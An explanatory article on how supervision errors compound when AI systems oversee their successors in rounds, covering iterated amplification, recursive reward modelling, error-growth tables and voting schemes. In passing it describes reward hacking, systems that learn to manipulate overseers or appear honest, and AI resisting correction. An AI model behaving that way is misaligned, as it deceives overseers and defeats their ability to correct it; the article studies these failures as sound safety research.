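# How errors compound when AI systems more capable than people are supervised in rounds

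## What a supervision error is and how it passes from one round to the next

Developers shape an AI system by feeding judgements back to it, such as a label that marks an answer as correct, a reward for good work, a preference between two drafts, or a verdict that the system is safe to release. These judgements make up the supervision signal, and the overseer is the person, AI model, or combination of the two that issues them. Supervision depends on the overseer's ability to tell good work from bad, and overseers lose that ability once a system does things they cannot follow. Several research groups have proposed similar solutions that work in rounds. In each round, a trusted AI system helps judge a somewhat stronger one, which then helps judge its own successor in the next round.

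A supervision error is a judgement in the supervision signal that differs from the ground truth, the correct answer that someone could in principle establish without relying on the overseer. Training usually tolerates a fair number of these errors if they affect only the first system. Over several rounds they can spread to later systems, because a system that learned from a wrong label helps produce the next set of labels. Researchers disagree about whether the errors then grow or stay within bounds, and much of the disagreement depends on which kind of error they are considering.

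### From costly checks to work that people cannot judge

Supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check is called scalable oversight. The term began in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which named five problems behind accidents with AI: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system earning its reward by a trick that defeats the designer's purpose), scalable oversight, unsafe exploration during learning, and bad behaviour in surroundings unlike those of training.

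Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans offices. The designer wants something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours spent inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns mostly from proxies that are quick to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor or whether the user looks pleased, and only occasionally from the full inspection. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug does well on visible dirt but badly at inspection. They frame this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward on a small fraction of its attempts but researchers score it on all of them. It therefore has to learn which proxies predict the true reward and when they stop doing so.

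In that picture, the designer has a check that gives the right answer but takes too long to run often. The designer knows the true objective, or can at least evaluate it, so each check can find errors that arose since the last one.

By 2022 the term "scalable oversight" had come to cover a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The time supervision takes then matters less, since a person with unlimited hours might still be unable to tell whether the work is right. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it as rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot judge it efficiently, which falls between the 2022 definition and the earlier one.

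Bowman and colleagues tested whether an unreliable model can help people judge better. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model does better than ordinary people on a task but worse than experts. Participants answered 100 specialised exam questions, or 100 questions about a long story with only five minutes to read it, while chatting with an assistant that made frequent mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only four people were counted on each task, and the researchers had an answer key to mark them against. Still, the result supports the basic premise of supervising in rounds, that help from a flawed system can improve a judgement. Some judgements were still wrong, and those errors would enter the next system's training.

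### Two schemes for supervising in rounds

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. Call the person H and the current AI system X. H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and thinks of a sub-question that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of these H puts the sub-answers together into an answer to the original question. The person and the copies of X form a stronger overseer than either would be alone, and building this overseer is the amplification. Then comes distillation: developers train X to produce the same final answer directly from the question, without the sub-questions. The improved X goes back to help H with harder questions, so that

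X(next) = Distill(Amplify(H, X)).

The loop can start with an X that answers at random. H ignores X and answers the easy questions unaided. X learns to copy H's answers and can then help H with slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with progressively harder ones.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's proposal, gives one condition for each half of the loop and describes both as probably necessary but probably not sufficient. Distillation has to produce a faster system that behaves as its overseer would have, without picking up aims of its own. Amplification has to combine many copies of a well-behaved system without making the whole misbehave. A supervision error is a small breach of either condition, and neither condition specifies how small a breach has to be to be acceptable.

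The 2018 experiments tested the loop on five puzzles with known answers. One was to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The others were to evaluate a variable from a list of definitions, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest path through a graph, and find the root of a tree. To learn where an item lands after 20 shuffles, the overseer asks where it lands after 10, then asks where the item in that position lands after 10 more. If the first answer is wrong, the second question is about the wrong item.

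Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary supervised learning from correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. For amplification, an expert would have to supply only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, and about 6,000 on the easiest task, compared with the tens of millions of labelled examples that supervised learning needed. Amplification needed so few because another model, a predictor, learned to imitate how H chose sub-questions and combined the replies, and then generated the training data in H's place.

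In these experiments, H was a hand-coded algorithm rather than a person. It always split questions correctly, and it received the true answer whenever it asked for a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. For the shortest-path task, it also checked whether a proposed next point was adjacent to the current one before relying on it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the researchers had put off using a human source of training signal because it "introduces complications". The experiments therefore show that the loop can run stably when only the learned models make mistakes, but not what happens when the overseer at the top makes them too.

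Even so, the results show some error passing upward. Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy separately for questions that needed different numbers of layers of decomposition. At each layer, the amplified overseer was slightly less accurate than X was at the layer below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once. X was in turn slightly less accurate than the overseer it was learning to imitate.

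The other scheme passes on scores instead of answers. In reward modelling, a person rates outcomes, a model learns to predict those ratings, and an AI agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed applying this recursively. The user trains the first agent with unaided feedback. At step *k*, the agent from step *k* − 1 helps the user evaluate what the new agent does, perhaps by summarising it, looking up facts or solving a sub-problem. The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading whole novels to rate them is slow, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the user rates the book with that help. Each assistant's task is easier than writing a novel, and the user trains the assistants by reward modelling too.

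Recursive reward modeling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It also assumes that the user divides the evaluation into parts that cover the whole task, since the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. With each round, the user carries out a smaller share of the evaluation, and each piece of human feedback has to guide more of it. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the training of the next, or whether training can dampen them.

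A system that imitates answers will reproduce wrong ones roughly as often as they appear in its training data, but a system that maximises a score tends to move toward whatever the score overrates. Leike and colleagues reprint a graph from earlier work on Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward-model score kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

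### One wrong judgement, followed through a round

OpenAI's 2018 announcement illustrated amplification with the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. In the smallest subtasks, the person decides whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Suppose an intruder leaves a line that resembles routine maintenance, and the person marks it as harmless.

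The wrong label enters the training set among thousands of correct ones, with nothing to mark it as wrong. Its effect on the new system depends on how the person labeled similar lines. If the person slipped once, the correct labels on similar lines will probably outweigh the wrong one, and a capable system may in any case do better than its labels (an effect called weak-to-strong generalization). If the person misjudges such lines every time, the wrong labels are consistent, and the easiest rule to learn is that lines that look like maintenance are harmless.

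In the next round, an overseer has to decide whether a whole server is under attack. The overseer cannot read the server's entire log and so relies on an assistant, which reports no suspicious lines. The overseer combines this report with other sub-answers, all of them correct, and concludes that the server is clean. The overseer reasoned well from the information available, but the label is wrong. The same thing happens for every server whose log contains lines of that kind, so a single habit in judging log lines produces many wrong labels for servers. In the following round, the error also affects verdicts about networks.

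The mistake also becomes harder to trace after distillation, because the new system answers the question about the server in one step. Christiano and colleagues note that the breakdown into sub-questions is an artefact of training, which the finished system need not follow. Someone who doubts the final verdict may therefore find no sub-answer about log lines to check.

Suppose every answer rests on ten sub-answers from the previous system, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If they always occur together, it is 1%, and if they never overlap, it is 10%. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers assembled from the models' own sub-answers. They proved that when a wrong sub-answer always spoils the result, the error rate of the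 combined label is at least that of the worst sub-answer and at most the sum of the error rates of all the sub-answers. An overseer who notices that one sub-answer clashes with the others can achieve a lower error rate. The pessimistic argument starts from what happens to the error rate over repeated rounds.

A supervision error has already spread this way in a commercial product, harmlessly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5%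 of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the personality prompt.

Developers reuse model outputs as training examples, which can pass a habit to the next model. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. The evidence that the reused data caused this is circumstantial, since OpenAI describes no training run that isolates its effect. This habit was also easy to detect because anybody can count mentions of goblins, but a word count would not reveal a false belief about which log lines are harmless.

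### Kinds of error

Whether an error survives a round depends a good deal on whether it is random or systematic. A random error happens by chance and would probably not recur if the overseer judged the same case again, while a systematic error recurs on every case of a certain kind. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on UK AISI's research into debate between AI systems, formalizes the distinction by treating the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. A procedure can overcome random error by sampling the same question enough times. More samples don't correct a systematic error because the judge keeps giving the same wrong answer, so the procedure has to find different questions on which the judge doesn't make that error.

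The post also warns that an error rate only has meaning relative to a particular mix of questions. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but AI systems trained to win a debate could steer them toward strange questions that they mostly get wrong. The 1% figure in the ten-part chain likewise applies only to a particular mix of questions.

Human bias can cause systematic error, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, treat it as a challenge for scalable oversight in general. But systematic error can also arise when no single judgement is identifiably bad. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, trained a small language model on peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, used it to review the following year's papers, and trained successor models on different mixtures of official and machine-written reviews.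 The successor trained only on official reviews gave 20.1% of its recommendations the low rating of 3. With only machine-written reviews, the share fell to 11.2%, and ratings bunched around 6. Exact agreement with the official recommendations fell only from 74.55% to 72.53%. Any one of those generous ratings might be defensible, and the error shows only in the whole set. Machine-written reviews in a second round made ratings and texts still more uniform for models that had already learned from such reviews. After a second round on official reviews alone, models that had learned from machine-written reviews in the first round were about as varied as models that had not.

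An error is undetected when the overseer doesn't know about it. The goblin habit was systematic but in the end impossible to miss, while a random slip in one label out of a million usually goes unseen but does little damage. Errors that are both systematic and undetected are more worrying, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument around them. The paper considers a chain in which one generation of AI agents helps researchers assess whether the next is safe, and the next, once approved, helps assess its own successor. The signal here is a safety verdict. The team can stop if it knows it has found no way to make the new agent safe, but if its assessment is convincing and mistaken, the chain continues with a faulty agent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this second outcome is likely to happen more often than chance would suggest,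 because training for reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

Mistakes are hardest to notice when they are in the answers used to grade a model. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found this problem in a benchmark of medical calculations whose labels came partly from language models. Developers who treated those labels as ground truth could bias the models they trained without noticing, because training would penalize correct calculations wherever the labels were wrong.

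A system can go wrong because the signal is wrong or because it fails to learn from a correct one. Leike and colleagues separate these two problems for reward models. If the reward model gives high reward to bad behaviour, the agent can exploit it, and the fix is a better reward model. If the rewards are correct but too sparse, or the agent explores too little, its behaviour still differs from what the rewards specify. Leike and colleagues call this difference the reward-result gap, and better ratings alone may not close it. The developers of *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), a vision model, make the same distinction when they review its mistakes after each round of training. They treat a disagreement between the model and a label only as a reason to investigate. They correct the label if they find it defective, and otherwise keep it and may give the example more weight in training.

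Shin and colleagues found that training labels built from sub-answers can cause errors even when every sub-answer is correct. In one experiment, their models learned to add long numbers by adding blocks of digits and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, which are both correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405. Training on labels made this way helped for a few rounds and then made the models worse, until the researchers filtered out sums that carry a digit across the join. In another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the filtered labels were correct but never included a run that crossed the join between two strings. The models did badly on those runs, and accuracy approached zero once the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in the separate strings.

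When AI systems are supervised in rounds, a learning error in one round can become a supervision error in the next. A system makes a learning error when it learns imperfectly from flawless labels. If it then helps oversee the next system, its wrong answers become part of the training signal, and the same fault is now a supervision error. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes this in models that generate their own labels for longer and longer sums. Inaccuracies at one length degrade the labels for the next, which the paper calls an error avalanche. An audit of the human labels in the first round would not reveal the fault, because it first appears in a label one round later.

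## The case that errors multiply until oversight fails

On the pessimistic view, supervision errors grow from round to round until the overseer's verdicts are worthless, even if the first system was very reliable. The simplest version of the argument extends the ten-part chain over several rounds. A system that learns to reproduce the first round's answers will be wrong as often as those answers are, and in the next round each answer depends on ten of that system's answers.

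### How fast uncorrected errors grow

If *e* is one system's error rate, the error rate of the next is

e(next) = 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰.

If the original system gets 1% of answers wrong, the error rate is 9.6% after one round, 63% after two and 99.996% after three. It climbs this fast because an answer after *n* rounds depends on 10ⁿ answers from the original system, and all of them have to be right. After three rounds that is a thousand answers, and if each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is about 1 in 23,000.

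| Rounds | Original answers behind each result | Failure rate if 1 original answer in 100 is wrong | Failure rate if 1 in 1,000,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Making the first system more reliable only delays the failure of oversight. If it is ten thousand times more reliable, the failure rate takes four more rounds to reach 63%.

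The calculation assumes that the ten sub-answers go wrong independently, that a single wrong one makes the final answer wrong, and that neither the overseer nor the training process corrects any errors. It also assumes that distillation copies the overseer perfectly, so the new system has the same error rate, and that the person who splits up the question and combines the replies makes no mistakes. Finally, it assumes that the 1% error rate holds for whatever sub-questions come up.

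Christiano raised the problem himself in October 2016, two years before he and his colleagues published their amplification experiments. In his example, the combined system failed 10% of the time. He warned that after several repetitions failure could become almost certain, however small the initial chance. He thought these cascading failures might defeat any attempt to build a powerful, well-behaved agent out of weak ones unless something restored reliability along the way. To do this, he proposed reliability amplification, in which several copies of an agent work together so that the group fails less often than one copy would.

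Christiano modelled an unreliable system as one that almost always behaves well but has a small chance of failing by acting as an adversary. This makes it more plausible that one bad part ruins the whole result, because an adversary would pick the sub-answer that does the most damage, while an honest mistake may be harmless or easy to spot.

### Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

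The calculation assumes that the result is right whenever all ten sub-answers are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted even this. He set out his objections in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), with Christiano's replies interspersed. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal, but Christiano accepted the difficulties as legitimate and agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them.

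Christiano had described an amplified system to Yudkowsky as a crowd of people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. If one of the replies were an order for a meal, it would not reflect the tastes of the person in the room, who doesn't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky argued that good people who operate a system they don't understand cannot make it do good, because their good intentions affect only the things they understand.

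Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks. Suppose the workers start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their one day. He could not see how they would ever invent the method, except by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program. In that case, no worker could tell whether the program was using the method for good or for harm.

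Christiano replied that his plan did not assume that good parts always make a good whole. He thought systems go wrong because of particular optimization pressures, so he proposed building weak agents free of such pressures, combining them without adding any, and repeating the process. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still collectively run a harmful search. For example, a large bureaucracy that searched for whatever its members approved of might learn to trick them into approving.

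Christiano thought their real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into small pieces. He suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running experiments on them. The amplification experiments published later in 2018 did not settle the question, because they used a hand-coded algorithm that always broke the puzzles down correctly.

Christiano had also offered AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a model of amplification. The program looks ahead through possible moves to improve on its neural network's first guess, then trains the network to predict the result of that search. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo has a precise outside measure of success to keep it on course. He contrasted it with a case in which developers start with a Go network that plays somewhat better when it has longer to think. They train a second network to jump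 straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps of thought, let the second think for longer, and so on. If the original network's judgement stops improving at some point, the chain can never get beyond that point, and there is no outside score to reveal the problem. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

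### Whether small deviations stay small

Yudkowsky was most interested in the role of imitation in Christiano's proposal. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and would avoid what Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A system trained only to pass the easy check may learn to do something hidden as well.

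How much of this protection an imperfect imitation keeps depends on how it is imperfect. Yudkowsky thought an AI known to behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would still be fairly safe. But an AI that people merely could not distinguish from a human might have any flaw that people cannot detect. If the AI's outputs were only close to a person's by some numerical measure, he expected a clever adversary to find harmful outputs within the permitted distance.

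Supervision in rounds adds a further difficulty, because later systems imitate groups of imitations. Yudkowsky called an imperfect copy of a person a D-imitation, where D is the degree of imperfection allowed, and a copy of a group of such copies a DD-imitation. One of his conditions for taking the scheme seriously was that people's good qualities survive both steps, which he wrote was not obvious to him. His argument shows that copying might lose good behaviour, but he didn't estimate how quickly, so it doesn't provide a growth rate like the one in the table.

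Yudkowsky estimated how hard rare deviations are to detect. He imagined a bureaucracy that exchanges a quadrillion messages, with an AI predicting what its human members would write. For each of a billion of those messages, the AI assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a harmful substitute, so about a thousand harmful messages would appear per run. Developers can test the AI against what real people write, but each test shifts the odds against a bad AI by only about one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take around seven million tests, each requiring a day of someone's thinking. Yudkowsky doubled the figure because, in a pool of a million such AIs, some bad ones would pass by luck. Christiano guessed that a small fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, though he had become pessimistic about using very large pools of predictors.

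Christiano also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't counting on it. He wanted a stronger overseer to examine how a weaker agent chose an action, and developers to search for situations where the agent would behave especially badly. The imitations could then make plenty of mistakes from lack of ability without acquiring harmful aims. He conceded that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either this kind of oversight or reliability proved impossible.

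A system might also go wrong without any copying error, because each round gives it new work. Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) argues that a system is safe only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is safe as long as it cannot affect which messages people send or receive. Armstrong accepted that developers could probably make each new system as safe as the previous one when it does the same tasks with the same actions open to it. But they build the new system to do more, so it also has to be safe with new tasks and new actions, and safety on the old ones doesn't guarantee that.

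In a comment under Armstrong's post, Wei Dai replied that Christiano meant each system to learn corrigibility rather than a complete set of human values. A corrigible system tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. Corrigibility might tolerate errors better than values do, because an AI with slightly wrong values may have a reason to stop people from correcting it, while an AI that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful would still accept correction. If so, small deviations would tend to shrink from one round to the next. Wei Dai added that this advantage "may well be a mirage", and that corrigibility might be as hard to learn, and as sensitive to error, as values.

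### Flaws that no copy can see

Critics of amplification argued in 2018 that errors would build up even if the human overseer made no mistakes and a vote among copies removed every error that a well-behaved copy could recognise. They argued that some flaws are invisible to all the copies. A vote only compares the copies with one another, so if they all learned the same flaw, they agree on the mistake and the vote doesn't remove it.

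Such flaws can arise even when the human's judgements are perfect, because the new system learns from the judgements without the memories behind them. A security analyst might mark a log line as suspicious because she remembers that the company retired that server last spring. The system has no information about the server, so it bases its rule on something in the text of the line, and the rule is only nearly right. In the next round, thousands of copies apply this rule to different sub-questions, and the flaw appears in many forms. The next system learns from all of them and adds slight misreadings of its own. Having the copies vote makes them agree more closely, but it doesn't stop them from drifting together away from the analyst's judgement.

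Armstrong described amplification and distillation as a "random walk in the space of minds", because only imperfect local criteria guide each step. The typical distance a purely random walk travels from its start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred steps take it about ten times as far as one. But selection can push every step in the same direction. Armstrong imagined an overseer who asks several copies for a plan and stops when one produces a plan the overseer likes. Training on the results favours systems that find such plans quickly, and he thought that within a few more rounds they would be very good at manipulating the overseer. By then the tools for spotting manipulation would also be corrupt, because they are built from the same systems. Looking for corrupt copies could make matters worse by favouring those best at appearing honest.

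Hidden flaws can get past a vote even when mistakes are independent in the way the growth calculation assumes. The calculation assumes that mistakes on different sub-questions are independent, while voting works only if copies answering the same sub-question make mistakes independently. Suppose 1 log line in 100 is an intrusion disguised as maintenance, and every copy calls such lines harmless. If disguised lines are scattered at random, a report on ten lines has a 9.6% chance of including at least one, and asking a thousand copies about each line would not catch any of them. The failure rate can then climb as it does in the table even though every vote is unanimous.

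Real mistakes of this kind would probably cluster. An intruder who disguises one line on a server is likely to disguise several, so fewer servers would be affected and the failure rate would grow more slowly. If the mistakes always occurred together, the failure rate would stay at 1%. A shared flaw therefore makes voting useless but does not necessarily make failures grow quickly. The rate of growth depends on how widely the cases that trigger the flaw are scattered.

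*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of work on AI systems that help to improve their successors, raises the same concern. It warns that oversight can fail when reviews depend on one another, and that a fault may persist through successive systems if a fix doesn't work. It recommends independent review and records of where each change came from. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a chain of safety assessments can mislead people in this way even if no AI deliberately sabotages it.

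### Which assumptions the conclusion needs

The pessimistic conclusion holds even if many errors are corrected. Suppose the overseer catches half of the wrong sub-answers in every round, or half of them turn out not to matter. The failure rate is then 4.9% after one round, 22% after two and 69% after three, so the collapse comes about one round later than it would without correction. With ten sub-answers per question, the rate keeps growing unless at most one wrong sub-answer in ten gets through and spoils the result. At exactly one in ten, the rate stays at about 1%. The pessimistic argument therefore requires only that checks let through more than a tenth of the errors, which is a weaker assumption than that nobody corrects anything.

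People who favour voting and debate between AI systems reject that weaker claim because they think a well-designed group of fallible overseers can catch enough mistakes to keep the rate down. Some correction is realistic when errors are conspicuous. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, employees immediately noticed the model's tendency to mention goblins, and the company added an instruction to the model's prompt to curb this.

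The argument assumes that each model copies its overseer's mistakes exactly. This is one of its weaker points, because training can remove mistakes or add new ones. Researchers who expect a stronger model to outperform its labels think training removes some of the overseer's mistakes. Christiano noted in 2016 that training by reward dampens random errors in particular. If an overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward for an action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a very bad action still scores badly. But distillation can also add mistakes, as it did in the amplification experiments. Even then, collapse is not inevitable. If checks halve the inherited error rate in each round and distillation adds one percentage point, the rate settles at around 2%.

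These calculations treat every mistake as equally likely to get through. People who see undetected errors as the main danger reject that assumption. Suppose two chains both start with 1% of answers wrong, and checks catch nine out of ten wrong sub-answers in the first round. In one chain, each mistake has a 90% chance of being caught in every round, and the failure rate stays at about 1% indefinitely. In the other, the checks catch every mistake of the visible kinds, and the remaining tenth are of a kind that no overseer can recognise in any round. If these hidden mistakes are scattered across sub-questions, and the wrong answers they lead to are just as hard to recognise, the failure rate is 1% after the first round, 9.5% after the second and 63% after the third. Because both chains have the same failure rate after one round, developers who measured it then could not tell which chain they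 were in.

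## The case that voting, debate and other redundant checks can hold errors down

Some researchers expect to build reliable oversight from unreliable overseers, much as engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic method in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). If a component sometimes gives the wrong output, a machine can contain three of them and use whichever output at least two of them give. Von Neumann assumed that the part that compares the outputs is unreliable too. Voting can't bring the error rate below that part's own failure rate, and if it fails more than one time in six, repeated votes make the output close to a coin toss. With good enough parts, though, a machine can vote after every stage of a calculation and keep errors from building up, however many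 stages there are.

### Three copies and a vote

Christiano's reliability amplification adapts this method to AI systems. In his 2016 version, three copies of the current system discuss a task, and each proposes an action. The copies then vote, each approving any number of the proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Suppose each copy fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and two copies that work properly always outvote one that fails. The group then fails only when at least two copies do. Exactly two fail with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), and all three with probability ε³, which adds up to

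3ε² − 2ε³.

If a single copy fails 1% of the time, the group fails about 0.03% of the time.

In the ten-part chain, the overseer can put each of the ten sub-questions to three copies and use the majority answer. The chance that at least one of the ten majority answers is wrong is about 0.3%, compared with 9.6% when nobody votes. The next system therefore starts with a lower error rate than its predecessor did. Its copies outvote mistakes even more reliably, and the rate after the second round is about 0.03%. Each round follows the rule

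e(next) = 1 − (1 − 3e² + 2e³)¹⁰.

When *e* is small, combining ten answers multiplies the error rate of each vote by about ten, so the rule is close to e(next) = 30e². The error rate then falls only if *e* is below 1/30, or 3.3%. The exact formula puts the limit at about 3.5%. A chain that starts just below the limit recovers slowly, while one that starts just above it gets slightly worse for a few rounds and then collapses.

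| Rounds | Failure rate starting from 1% | Starting from 3% | Starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| 4 | below 0.0001% | 0.4% | 23% |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 0.05% | 77% |

With five copies instead of three, the limit rises to about 11%. The copies also have to vote on each answer before the overseer combines them. If the overseer combines ten unchecked answers and has three copies vote only on the finished result, the 1% error rate has already grown to 9.6%, and the vote lowers it only to 2.6%. If the overseer repeats that procedure, the error rate reaches 13% after the second round and 86% after the third.

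Distillation sets a minimum error rate, much as von Neumann's voting component did. If training adds half a percentage point of new errors each round, the chain's error rate settles at about 0.6%. If it adds more than about 0.85 percentage points, the chain eventually fails even if the first system was perfect. Christiano expected such limits, and wrote that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure would limit what the group could achieve.

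The calculation also assumes that two good copies always spot a bad proposal. If they chose at random, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, and the group would fail as often as one copy. Any advantage over chance makes the group more reliable, and Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure would turn a small advantage into a large one. A single vote in the ten-part chain needs a large advantage from the start. Consulting three copies triples the chance that one of them makes a bad proposal, and combining ten answers multiplies the remaining risk by ten. For the error rate not to grow, the bad proposal must therefore win less than about one time in thirty.

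### What voting costs

The copies spend time arguing about proposals and criticising each other's choices, which leaves less time for the task. Voting therefore makes a group more reliable but less capable than it could be. Breaking questions up and combining the answers has the opposite effect. Christiano asked when alternating between the two methods can improve both reliability and capability.

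Let Δ′ be the capability gained by one step of amplification, and R′ the factor by which that step makes failures more common. Let Δ be the capability lost to one step of voting, and R the factor by which voting makes failures rarer. The designer comes out ahead if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The inequality has logarithms because the factors multiply from one step to the next. Undoing one R′-fold increase in failures takes log R′/log R steps of voting, and each step lowers capability by Δ. The net gain in capability is Δ′ − Δ(log R′/log R), which is positive exactly when the inequality holds.

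In the first round of the ten-part chain, R′ is about 10 and R is about 34, so log R is about 1.5 times log R′. The vote is therefore allowed to lose up to about 1.5 times as much capability as the decomposition gains. It is hard to tell whether real systems meet this condition, because researchers have no agreed unit for capability. Christiano thought it quite plausible but far from certain that they do.

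The condition is easiest to meet if voting squares the failure rate, as a majority of three roughly does. R then grows as failures become rarer, and a starting system that is reliable enough can always improve on both counts. Christiano called this "basically the 'best case'". He thought voting would more likely cut failures by a fairly constant factor, because well-behaved agents will sometimes fail to agree with each other or to recognise a bad proposal.

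Agreement is difficult when a task has many acceptable answers. Three computers adding the same two numbers should get the same sum, but three good writers asked for a speech will write three different ones. Christiano imagined a system that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad answer. If copies of the system that give good answers cannot recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

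Tasks that take many steps make this worse. Three agents may each propose a sensible first move in a different long-term plan, and choosing one move commits the group to the plan behind it. If the agent that devised the plan fails later, the other two may not know how to carry on. Christiano proposed that the agents develop a shared plan that any of them could continue, but that requires them to put into words what each had in mind.

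Voting also works badly if the agents have unequal abilities. A misbehaving human-level agent can argue with two others on fairly even terms, but a malicious superintelligence in a group with two people would probably influence the decision far more than either of them, even when it was wrong. The two people might still reject its proposal, but it could tip the choice between theirs towards the one with the subtler flaw.

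Finally, the copies have to be right more often than wrong on the particular question. Three copies that each have a 60% chance of error on a hard question will reach a wrong majority 65% of the time. Copies that share a flaw agree on the same mistake, so voting doesn't correct it.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest practical success for voting so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more, because a single wrong move ruins the attempt.

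Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. For each move, their system kept asking for answers until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, the winner is right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose *p* is 99.9%, roughly the model's accuracy when its replies were short. A lead of two votes leaves about one mistake per million moves, so the complete solution would probably contain at least one. A lead of three leaves about one per billion. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

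Longer tasks need little extra voting, because the lead in votes an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. However, the system has to vote on each step separately to keep the amount of computation down. If each call makes many moves before a vote, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long sequences rarely match from beginning to end.

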